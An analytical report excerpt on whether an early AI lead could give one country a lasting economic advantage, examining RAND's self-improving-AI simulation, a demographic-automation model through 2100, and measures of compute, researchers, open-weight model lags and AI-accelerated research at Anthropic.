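The share of runs with a given outcome depends on how often the analyst tried each assumption, so the results don't mean that an early AI lead has a 50 per cent chance of making one country 100 times as rich as another. RAND's *Exploratory Modeling* page lists the report as an example of a method that Bankes (1992) explained in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*. Bankes argued that when nobody can check a model against reality, a run is an experiment on the model, not a prediction about the world. Such experiments can show where a set of assumptions leads.

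The result depends mostly on the range chosen for λx. The simulation drew λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of draws were positive, meaning they assumed that AI improves itself faster than others can copy it. Within the ranges Sytsma chose for the other parameters, a positive λx always makes the gap grow. These choices therefore guaranteed that at least 62.5 per cent of runs would diverge, apart from chance variation in the draws.

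Splitting the runs by the sign of λx gives a more useful result. The figures below are approximate because they assume that exactly 62.5 per cent of the 4,000 draws were positive.

| | Converge | Diverge, below 100-fold | Reach 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI (about 2,500 runs) | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| No self-improving AI (about 1,500 runs) | 56% | 38% | 5% |

In the model, a 100-fold gap occurs about 13 per cent of the time if the chance of self-improving AI in this sense is 10 per cent, and about 70 per cent of the time if that chance is 90 per cent. The simulation provides no evidence about which chance is more realistic.

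Sytsma derived the upper limit of λx from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, who estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. They suggest that AI able to do all AI research might cut this to a month or two, which they call a ballpark figure and a matter of speculation. Sytsma took a fourfold speed-up, assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's gain would escape copying, and got

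0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

which he rounded down to 0.5. The 1.4 is today's rate of progress in logarithms. Nothing in the report supports the assumption that a quarter escapes copying, and the answer depends heavily on it. If only a tenth did, the limit would be 0.21, and 41 per cent of draws would be positive instead of 62.5.

Another problem is that this calculation gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, whereas λx is supposed to measure how much that speed rises as the lead grows. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good as the follower's. If the leader had a steady advantage of 0.5 a year and copying closed the gap at a rate of 0.15, the technology gap would level off at about 28-fold. Eth and Davidson's figures can therefore support a very large lead, but not necessarily a self-reinforcing one.

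The lower limit of −0.30 has a firmer basis because it comes from studies of how fast research loses its value. But λx combines self-improvement and copying in a single parameter, so a value of 0.1 could mean weak self-improvement that nobody copies or strong self-improvement that rivals copy quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how countries might verify limits on AI, models the two separately. Its follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, but that learning stops if the follower gets ahead. Separating the two effects would make it easier to use evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, since that evidence bears on how fast a leader can advance but not on how much of the gain it can keep.

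Positive values of λx also have extreme effects because the equation compounds the logarithm of the lead. Suppose the leader's technology starts out 65 per cent better and only λx affects the lead.

| λx | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 1.3 times as good | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| 0.10 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 5.7 | 440 | about 10³² |

The average positive draw was 0.25. No economy will ever have technology 10³² times as good as another's, so the equation must fail well before the gap gets that large. Sytsma describes the equation as an approximation around a reference point, and notes that if copying got easier as the gap grew, fewer runs would diverge and those that did would settle at a large but finite gap. The report shows that its patterns hold for other thresholds, such as a 50-fold gap. This is expected, because a run with strong self-improvement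 passes 100-fold soon after 50-fold.

The head start can also be extreme. A value of 0.5 for φ makes the leader's technology 65 per cent better after a year. If capital is fast and the leader has average head starts in technology, deployment and hardware for 24 months, the leader is about seven times as rich when the head starts end, before feedback or catch-up has any effect. With the largest head starts, it is about 55 times as rich. Some of the 100-fold gaps in the 24-month rows are therefore weak evidence of whether an ordinary early lead would grow.

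If AI improves itself faster than others can copy it, nothing in the model stops the leader from pulling away. Otherwise, most leads fade or grow slowly, and very large gaps require both strong learning from deployment and heavy reinvestment in hardware.

### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a 100-fold gap. He reran the simulations that had reached one, starting from the moment when the income gap first passed fivefold, with some parameters changed to represent two kinds of policy.

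Full-stack denial stops the leader from getting advanced chips and restricts the supplies it needs to build infrastructure. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by a fifth, tightens the hardware brake by 40 per cent, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. Ecosystem containment keeps the leader's AI out of allied and third countries through technical standards, government purchasing rules and lists of trusted suppliers. At medium strength, it cuts ρ by a fifth and β by a tenth, and lowers λz by 0.02. The weak versions are half as large as the medium ones, and the strong versions are one and a half times as large.

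| Policy | Strength | Avoided, with self-improving AI | Avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Even strong denial avoided a 100-fold gap in only 11.5 per cent of runs with self-improving AI, and where it failed, it delayed the gap by 1.3 years on average. Without self-improving AI, strong denial avoided the gap in 92.8 per cent of runs. Containment did little in either case.

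This contrast comes partly from the size of the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, which is small compared with its average positive value of 0.25. It can make λx negative only in runs where λx started below 0.06, about an eighth of the positive range. In runs where λx was already negative, a modest push could tip the balance towards convergence. To stop the leader's research from speeding up, a policy would have to change λx much more, and Sytsma didn't test one that did.

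The 20-year limit adds to the contrast. A run that would have reached a 100-fold gap after 14.5 years counts as avoided if the policy delays it by six years, even if the gap is still growing, while a run that would have reached it after ten years needs a delay of more than ten. Under strong denial, 85.5 per cent of the runs without self-improving AI ended with a gap below 50-fold, so the policy did more than push runs just past the deadline. There were only about 80 such runs, so each one shifts the percentages by more than a point.

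Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. Timing clearly helps when AI can improve itself, as strong denial that began early avoided a 100-fold gap about 25 per cent of the time. Without self-improvement, force seems to matter more than timing. Strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial. A follower that knew AI was not improving itself would have some time to prepare a forceful response. But it might not know, and waiting to find out would hurt its chances if AI turned out to be improving itself.

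A follower also has to be able to carry out these policies. Denial works only if the follower controls something the leader can't easily replace, such as ASML's chipmaking machines. American controls on chip exports to China are the reverse case, since the US is usually seen as the leader. In the model, denial costs the follower nothing and the leader never retaliates, even though the leader is by then five times as rich per person.

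### What the model leaves out

The two economies don't trade goods or services with each other. Sytsma notes that trade could help or hurt the follower, since buying AI-intensive products from the leader would make it richer but might also lead it to do less to develop its own. The model includes no other countries, so the follower can't rent AI from a third party, form an alliance or pool its market with others. Sytsma's model also has no counterpart to Davidson's threshold of half of world output, because each gap depends only on how the leader compares with one follower.

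In the model, the follower can catch up but never overtake, because nothing in the equations pushes it ahead once the gaps are gone. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), which simulates China and the United States, does allow overtaking. In that simulation, the United States keeps a stable lead as long as AI assists human workers. Once AI agents produce things on their own, output depends more on the number and capability of a country's agents, and China may narrow the gap or even move ahead. Like Sytsma's results, this one depends on the growth rates the modellers assumed.

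Governments in the model also don't react to what they expect each other to do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race to AGI as a game between rivals and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or the spread of AGI to more actors, could give them reasons to cooperate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns that it is a serious risk to national security to race for AGI in the belief that the first country to get it will have an overwhelming and lasting lead. It favors making the American AI industry more resilient instead. Sytsma's results could easily encourage such a race, though he says they don't justify aggressive policies and that he is not recommending any.

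A lead in income is also only part of a lead in power. CNAS lists five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control over AI, and political effects at home and abroad. Sytsma assumes that AGI always does what its operators intend, so a leader never loses ground through an AI accident.

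The simulation hardly includes human capital. It treats people as a fixed quantity of labour that AI can completely replace, so their skills don't affect whether a gap grows. The qualities that Ding and Mazarr care about might still affect the gap indirectly. A country with many engineers who can adapt AI to new uses should have a higher ρ, and a follower with good schools and institutions should catch up faster. But these values stay constant during a run, so they don't change if a country invests in its people or lets their skills decline.

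In an appendix, Sytsma uses algebra to work out what happens if AI can't fully replace human labour, but reports no new simulation runs. With imperfect substitution, extra AI adds less to a country's effective labour while people still do much of the work. If the elasticity of substitution is 2 and a country's AI does as much work as its people, 10 per cent more AI adds about 5 per cent to effective labour. If AI does 100 times as much work as people, the same increase adds about 9 per cent, close to the 10 per cent it would add under perfect substitution. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution changes the timing and size of the gap but doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage.

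That conclusion covers only elasticities above one. With an elasticity of 0.3, the figure Jones and Tonetti use between tasks, the same formula gives a leader with unlimited AI only 35 per cent more effective labour than a follower whose AI does as much work as its people, because the leader would run out of people to do the rest. Deployment alone could then never produce a 100-fold gap. Self-improving AI still could, because in this model better technology also makes people more productive, without limit. The debate about bottlenecks is over whether it would do so for a nurse or an electrician.

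The simulation also holds population fixed, leaving out migration and ageing, though both would change the size of the workforce considerably over 20 years. Sytsma mentions that a leader growing rich on AI might attract immigrants and gain even more, while countries where AI displaced many workers might lose people.

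## A simulation of ageing, immigration and AI through 2100

Sytsma held population fixed, but the great powers' populations will change a lot this century. The United Nations expects China to shrink from 1.4 billion people in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* (2024). In *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) simulate how ageing, migration and automation together would change each country's share of world output. (The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper as *The Global Transition*.) They find that very rapid automation and China's falling birth rate would both favour the United States.

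### How the model works

The model divides the world into 17 regions. China, India, Russia and the United States each have their own, while Japan shares one with South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong. Each region has overlapping generations, with people of every age from 0 to 100. People start work between 18 and 21, save, retire on a pension and die at an age they can't predict. A region's age mix matters because workers produce its output and pay for its pensions, while older people own much of its wealth.

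In the model, every region produces the same all-purpose good using capital and workers from three skill groups. Benzell and colleagues define the groups so that each earned a third of its region's wages in 2017, so "skill" means earning power rather than schooling. The top group makes up 4 per cent of Americans and 6 per cent of Chinese. Children inherit their parents' group, so no country in the model can strengthen itself by educating its people.

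Each year, every region chooses between the technology it used in 2017 and its frontier automation technology, which relies more on capital and less on low-skilled workers. It picks whichever produces more at current wages and interest rates. A country with cheap labour may therefore produce more by keeping its 2017 technology for decades.

If the three skill groups are treated as one, output is

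Q = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity and α is capital's share of income. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one, as in the square-root rule that gave countries P and Q their middle result. Capital moves freely between regions, so each region attracts as much as it can use profitably at the going cost, R. Output then works out as

Q = L × A^(1/(1−α)) × (α/R)^(α/(1−α))

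At a given cost of capital, output is proportional to the number of workers, however large α becomes. In this model, automation can make each worker far more productive, but a country with half as many workers as another still produces half as much.

### What a new population forecast changes

Benzell and colleagues ran the model with the UN's 2017 population forecast and again with its 2024 forecast, then varied immigration, fertility and the speed of automation.

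| Assumptions | US share of world output, 2100 | China's share, 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 population forecast | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| 2024 population forecast | 14.4% | 14.9% |
| 2024 forecast, no US immigration | 9.2% | 15.9% |
| 2024 forecast, lower fertility everywhere | 16.5% | 11.3% |
| 2024 forecast, accelerating AI | 16.7% | 16.0% |
| 2024 forecast, transformative AI | 25.3% | 16.9% |
| 2017 forecast, transformative AI | 20.3% | 29.5% |

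These shares are not comparable with Davidson's figure of 25 per cent for the United States today, because the model starts in 2017 with the United States and China each producing roughly 16.5 per cent of world output, which is close to their shares at purchasing power parity. The choice of measure also affects how much the United States appears to have declined. Benzell and colleagues cite estimates that the American share fell from 27.3 per cent in 1950 to 15 per cent in 2024, whereas Marginal Revolution's *Some fertility and AI forecasts* (2026) points out that the share is slightly higher now than in 1980.

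China loses ground under the newer forecast because it has fewer workers. The number of Chinese aged 25 to 54 in 2100 is 170 million instead of 340 million, and China's output is 48 per cent lower than under the older forecast. Output per worker grows at the same rate under both.

The starting point of 25.6 per cent is more an assumption than a finding. Benzell and colleagues chose each region's productivity growth so that, with the 2017 population forecast, its output in 2100 would match an existing long-run projection. A different projection would have given very different shares. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2022) used an earlier version of the model in *The Future of Global Economic Power*. They found that if recent productivity growth continued, India would produce a third of world output in 2100 and China over a fifth. With a more sophisticated productivity forecast, which they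 thought less plausible, the two countries together produced only 16 per cent.

The American gain of three percentage points is also doubtful. In the model, the United States has 374 million people in 2100 under the 2017 forecast and 420 million under the 2024 one. But the UN's figures, listed in another of the paper's tables, are 447.5 million and 421 million, so the UN lowered its forecast. Benzell and colleagues don't explain the difference. If output changes roughly in proportion to population, using the UN's 2017 figure would have reduced the American gain to about one percentage point. The estimate of China's loss doesn't have this problem.

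Fertility may fall further than the UN expects. A new paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author predicts that world population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, instead of the UN's 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to a Chinese news report (红星新闻, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, 2026). That is closer to the model's low-fertility run, in which population peaks at 8.6 billion in about 2052. In that run, China's share falls to 11.3 per cent, while the American share rises because immigrants keep arriving.

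### Pensions and foreign wealth

Ageing also reduces the share of a country's output that its government can use against rivals. In China, pensions rise from 4.9 per cent of GDP in 2017 to 15.1 per cent in 2100, and payroll tax rises from 10.7 to 38.1 per cent of covered wages. A state with these commitments would find it harder to pay for a navy than one with the same GDP and a younger population. Beckley's objection to gross measures of power applies here, because GDP doesn't subtract the cost of supporting pensioners.

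However, older populations also own more assets. By 2100, without faster automation, Chinese savers own $1,046 trillion of assets, while firms in China use only $714 trillion of capital. Firms in the United States use more capital than American savers own, and foreigners own more than half of the capital there. China therefore receives 15.6 per cent of world income and the United States 13.6 per cent, although their shares of output are almost equal.

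### Immigration as a source of American power

The UN's 2024 forecast assumes that the United States will gain 1.3 million people from migration in 2100. Benzell and colleagues simulated what would happen if net immigration stopped in 2025. The American population peaks at 347 million in 2035 and falls to 268 million by 2100, and output ends up 39 per cent lower than it would otherwise be. Most immigrants arrive at working age, so stopping immigration also raises the payroll tax rate in 2100 from 28.2 to 33.9 per cent.

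Very little of this shows up by 2050, when the American share of world output is 12.8 per cent without immigration and 14.3 per cent with it. A government could close the border and see only a modest relative loss for 25 years. By then, the workforce would be missing both the immigrants and the children they would have had.

The estimate probably understates the relative loss, because the model leaves out the people who don't move to the United States. In reality they would work elsewhere, and some would add to the output of America's rivals.

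### Why transformative AI favours the United States

"Transformative" has a narrower meaning here than AGI. In the baseline, without faster automation, capital's share of American income rises from 34 per cent in 2017 to 37 per cent in 2050, in line with the trend since 1980. In the accelerating case, the share grows about four times as fast as in the baseline and reaches 44 per cent. In the transformative case, it grows about ten times as fast and reaches 60 per cent, then stays there. Workers still earn the other 40 per cent, so people remain necessary despite very heavy automation.

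In the simulation, transformative AI raises output mainly by attracting more capital. Benzell and colleagues rely on a study of French factories, which found that output rises by 0.3 per cent for each percentage point added to capital's share if the factory keeps the same workers and machines. At that rate, the technology alone would add about 8 per cent to output. But simulated American output in 2050 is 90 per cent higher than without it, because the technology makes extra capital much more useful and investors supply it.

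Much of that capital comes from other countries. In the simulation, world output in 2050 is only 2 per cent higher under transformative AI, and China's is 17 per cent lower. So for the first few decades, AI mostly moves production between countries, and it changes their relative power far more than the world's total wealth.

The United States attracts the capital partly because it adopts the technology immediately. American workers are expensive, so replacing them saves a lot of money. Chinese wages were about a fifth of American wages in 2017, so China delays adoption until 2042, when its wages have risen enough to make the switch worthwhile. India, Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa don't adopt it this century. Lower corporate taxes also help the United States compete for investment.

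The United States is still ahead in 2100 partly because Benzell and colleagues assume that its productivity will then be 32 per cent higher than China's. Early adoption can't explain the lead, because China will have adopted nearly 60 years before. Higher productivity attracts capital, which raises output further, and this effect is larger when capital's share, α, is higher. The exponent 1/(1−α) in the equation for output represents this effect. A 32 per cent lead in productivity gives 55 per cent more output per worker when capital's share is 37 per cent, and about 100 per cent more when it is 60 per cent.

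The American lead therefore depends on a productivity forecast that has little to do with AI. If China's productivity caught up completely by 2100, its output would roughly double under the equation, to about $320 trillion, against $238 trillion for the United States. Ding and Mazarr would say that the qualities they study determine whether China catches up, but this model treats the outcome as a fixed assumption.

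The US lead over China also depends on immigration. Benzell and colleagues report no run that combines transformative AI with closed borders. But if losing immigrants reduced US output by the same 39 per cent even with transformative AI, the United States would produce about $144 trillion in 2100, less than China's $160 trillion.

### Whether ageing countries automate faster

In the model, ageing speeds up automation only slightly, and wages affect its timing much more. Switching to the newer forecast, which has an older population, brings China's adoption of transformative AI forward from 2044 to 2042.

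Evidence from actual countries suggests a stronger link. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries whose workforces were ageing faster adopted more industrial robots and developed more automation technology. They argue this is because ageing creates a shortage of middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in factories. The effect was largest in industries that relied most on these workers, which makes it less likely that the link arose only because ageing countries happened to be rich.

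East Asia fits this pattern. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 1,012 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in South Korea in 2023, 470 in China, 419 in Japan and 295 in the United States. Part of the difference comes from these Asian countries' large car and electronics industries, which use many robots in any country. But China's figure is hard to reconcile with the simulation, because China already had more robots per factory worker than the United States when its wages were much lower. This may be because its government subsidises robots and its manufacturers make them cheaply. If China treats AI the same way, it will adopt it before 2042.

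Whether machines have made up for missing workers depends on the measure. Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, in *The Wealth of Working Nations*, found that Japan's output per working-age adult grew by about 32 per cent between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than America's. But the number of such adults shrank, so Japan's total output grew much more slowly and the country fell behind America as a power. These figures cover every source of productivity, so they don't show how much machines contributed.

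Machines may help least with the work that ageing creates. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka studied robots in Japanese nursing homes, using differences in local subsidies to isolate the robots' effect. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and found it easier to keep them. The robots made the jobs more bearable, which is useful in a country short of carers, but they didn't reduce the number of people needed.

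South Korea and China are harder to judge. South Korea's steepest population decline is still to come. China's working-age population has been shrinking for about a decade, but workers were also moving from farms to more productive jobs in cities, so its continued economic growth is weak evidence that robots replaced workers. The simulation's projection is optimistic for the region that includes Japan and South Korea, where the number of people aged 25 to 54 falls by 60 per cent by 2100 while output grows by 2.1 per cent a year, as fast as America's. Most of that optimism comes from assumed productivity growth.

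### Why RAND's gaps are so much larger

Sytsma measured gaps in income per person, so comparing the two simulations requires dividing each country's share of world output by its population. This gives the following ratios of American to Chinese output per person.

| | 2017 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster automation | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Transformative AI | 4.2 | 5.7 | 2.3 |

Transformative AI widens the gap at first, but by 2100 the gap is smaller than it was in 2017. In Sytsma's terms, the United States gets a first-mover advantage that fades, but it never gets a decisive economic advantage. About half of his runs reach a 100-fold gap within 20 years.

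The biggest difference is that Benzell and colleagues leave out self-improving AI, which was included in the runs that produced almost all of RAND's 100-fold gaps. In their model, productivity follows a preset path, the frontier technology stops advancing in 2050, and using more AI doesn't speed up a country's research.

The two models also differ in how well machines can replace people. Sytsma assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for workers, so ten times as much AI eventually means nearly ten times as much effective labour. In Benzell and colleagues' equation, with capital's share at 60 per cent, ten times as much capital produces only four times as much output. On that equation, a country would need more than 2,000 times as much capital per worker as an equally advanced rival to be 100 times as productive.

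Because investors can move their money anywhere, the United States can automate much faster than its own savings would allow. But it has to compete for a limited pool of savings, which raises the world's after-tax return on capital in 2050 from 2.8 to 7.4 per cent and makes further investment more expensive. Once China adopts the technology, it can attract capital too. In Sytsma's model, the two blocs don't share a pool of savings, and in his fast-capital runs the leader gets its extra capital without anyone saving more.

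Neither assumption about capital fits two hostile powers well. In Benzell and colleagues' simulation, Chinese savers help pay for the automation that puts the United States ahead, and neither government objects. China already limits how much money its citizens can send abroad, and the United States screens foreign investment for security risks. If either country tightened these rules, the American boom would be smaller and China would keep more capital at home.

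The only gap in the simulation that approaches RAND's threshold is between the United States and sub-Saharan Africa. American output per person was about 17 times as high as the region's in 2017, and under transformative AI it is about 60 times as high in 2100. The gap widens this much without self-improving AI. African labour stays too cheap for the new technology to be worth adopting, so capital goes elsewhere, and Benzell and colleagues assume that the region's productivity never catches up.

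## Measurements of which countries make, use and depend on advanced AI

The simulations above make assumptions about how large a head start the leading country has and how fast others can follow. Researchers can now make rough real-world estimates of both. The United States has most of the world's AI hardware and the best models. China employs more of the top researchers, and its best models are a few months behind. People in more than 20 countries use AI more than Americans do. No country makes everything it needs for AI.

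### Computing power and money

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022. Its share for the first half of 2026 was 78 per cent. China had about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to a Taiwanese news report on the estimate (何映辰, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*). The United States therefore has about seven times as much capacity as China, and nearly 30 times as much per person.

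China has about 18 per cent of all AI chips but a smaller share of their total computing power, because the average AI chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. Epoch attributes this gap to American export controls and to China's reliance on weaker chip models.

The estimate rests mainly on customs records, which are informative because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. These records would miss smuggled chips and might undercount chips that Chinese firms make and package at home. They also don't show who uses the hardware, since a Chinese company can rent computing power in another country. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) gives slightly different shares for May 2025, with 75 per cent of the performance of large AI chip clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Because the two estimates measure different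 things, the difference between them doesn't show that China's share has fallen.

All such shares go out of date quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, roughly 70 per cent of the world's capacity is less than a year old, so a country has to keep buying hardware to keep its lead.

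America's lead looks still larger in rankings of individual sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports, using Epoch's figures, that China had only three of the 60 largest AI data centres in July 2026. But the list includes both working sites and ones under construction, and their combined capacity equals only about 27 per cent of the AI compute now in use. China could have a lot of hardware in sites too small to be listed.

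The gap in private investment was even wider in 2024, the latest year covered by CFR's *AI's Economic Winners*. American investors put more than $109 billion into AI, against $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. These figures exclude government spending, which matters much more in China. The Chinese government has spent an estimated $900 billion over ten years on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology combined. Nobody has published a clear figure for the AI share, so the true ratio of Chinese to American AI spending is unknown.

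AI data centres need electricity as well as money and chips. China already generates twice as much electricity as the United States, and some American states have started to resist new data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. If the United States ran short of electricity while China got better chips, the present shares could change within two or three years.

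### Where the top researchers work

About 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones, according to CFR. If the trend of the past ten years continues, China will have twice as many researchers as the United States by 2028. China also received nearly 70 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and 2025.

China has long trained more top AI researchers than it employs. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that China trains close to 50 per cent of them, and says that the United States attracts the most talented. If the training and employment figures cover the same group, China loses, on net, about 13 per cent of the world's top researchers to other countries after training them. China could therefore gain a good deal of talent at America's expense, without training more people, if fewer of its graduates left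 or more of them returned.

How much weight these numbers deserve depends on what "top" means. Counts of researchers usually rely on published papers, but the leading American companies keep many of their best methods secret. Someone who stopped publishing in 2023 to train models at OpenAI may be missing from the data despite having become more important. Patent counts can overstate a country's strength, because a government can encourage people to file many patents that are worth little. China's rise in research is real, but these counts don't show whether it has as many of the few hundred people who know how to train a leading model as the United States does.

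### How far behind China's best models are

Comparing the models themselves avoids some of these problems. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight model as the number of days between its release and that of the first publicly available proprietary model to score at least as well. To compare models released years apart, it uses the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which keeps a common scale over time.

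On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. China therefore trails the best American models by about three months and leads the best American open-weight models by about the same amount.

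The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. A difference of a few points on the index can also change the lag by weeks, because the frontier advances in steps when companies release new models. The method compares open models with closed ones rather than countries, so it wouldn't count a Chinese company's best model if the company kept it closed, or any unreleased American models.

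Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI compares open and closed models on its index, which combines many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does the same for hacking and computer security. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the programming tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of test questions, eight of them private.

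| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public test questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Barry | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private test questions | 8 to 10 months |

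The difference between public and private questions is the most revealing, because developers can train on public questions, either deliberately or because the questions are in the text they collect from the internet. This inflates their models' scores. If it happens more with open-weight models, those models are further behind in ordinary work than the headline figures suggest. Three months is probably close to the low end of the true gap, which could well be two or three times as long for ordinary work.

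### Learning from a rival's model

One reason the gap stays short is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends many questions to the stronger model, collects the answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to imitate the rest. Learning from worked solutions takes far less computing than finding them by trial and error, so distillation is especially useful to a country that is short of chips.

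*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train AI on the outputs of American models. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers were also training systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

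People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. The documents can't settle this, because they show that many people distil American models but not how good Chinese models would be without distillation. Chinese developers also have strong researchers and read the same published papers as everyone else. There would be better evidence if American companies blocked most distillation for a period. If Chinese models then fell several months further behind, that would strongly support the American official's claim.

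Distillation also gives a follower less than buying a machine and taking it apart would. The follower needs continued access to the stronger model, and a model that only imitates another tends to remain somewhat worse. In Sytsma's terms, distillation narrows the technology gap but not the hardware gap.

### Whether elite researchers still matter

The number of top researchers would matter less if AI did the research. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

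METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. On those figures, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

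The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this as one important limitation. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it may overstate progress on messier work.

Anthropic publishes a measure of how much its model Claude contributes to the company's AI research and development. Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026). Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of it. The figures should be treated with caution because they rely on ratings from Anthropic's own models, though in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* the company promises outside evaluators access to check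 such figures.

AI leading 26 per cent of the work can't by itself explain a doubling. If that work had taken 26 per cent of the researchers' time and now took none, they could spend all their time on the other 74 per cent and would finish 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. A larger speed-up would have to come mostly from the work that people and AI do together, in which case skilled people keep their value. METR's researchers likewise understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's staff saw signs that this might change soon.

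What a country needs for research is therefore changing from people alone to people with compute. A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If w is the weight of compute in research and the rest of the weight falls on top researchers, then

American research capacity ÷ Chinese research capacity = (32/37)^(1 − w) × (72/10)^w

| Weight of compute (w) | United States relative to China |
|---|---|
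| 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 7.2 |

China leads only if compute is given a weight below about 7 per cent. This threshold is only illustrative, because companies use much of their compute to serve customers and nobody knows the right weight. But it makes China's lead in researchers look fragile. AI that does research may also make a small number of people more valuable than ever. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and anyone who chose their problems well would have had far more influence than any researcher had ten years ago.

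America's advantage in compute has so far given it a lead of months. The lags measured at release don't clearly show that faster research at Anthropic has left Chinese developers further behind in time. But the same lag creates a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as models that lag by 4.4 months can. If the doubling time halved, the same lag would let them handle tasks about three times as long. Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months, which would shrink the lag if it continued.

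Anthropic required METR to redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect what the company called "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This partly supports Kokotajlo's view that a leader would keep its best methods to itself, but it doesn't show how long the secrets will last.

### Who uses AI

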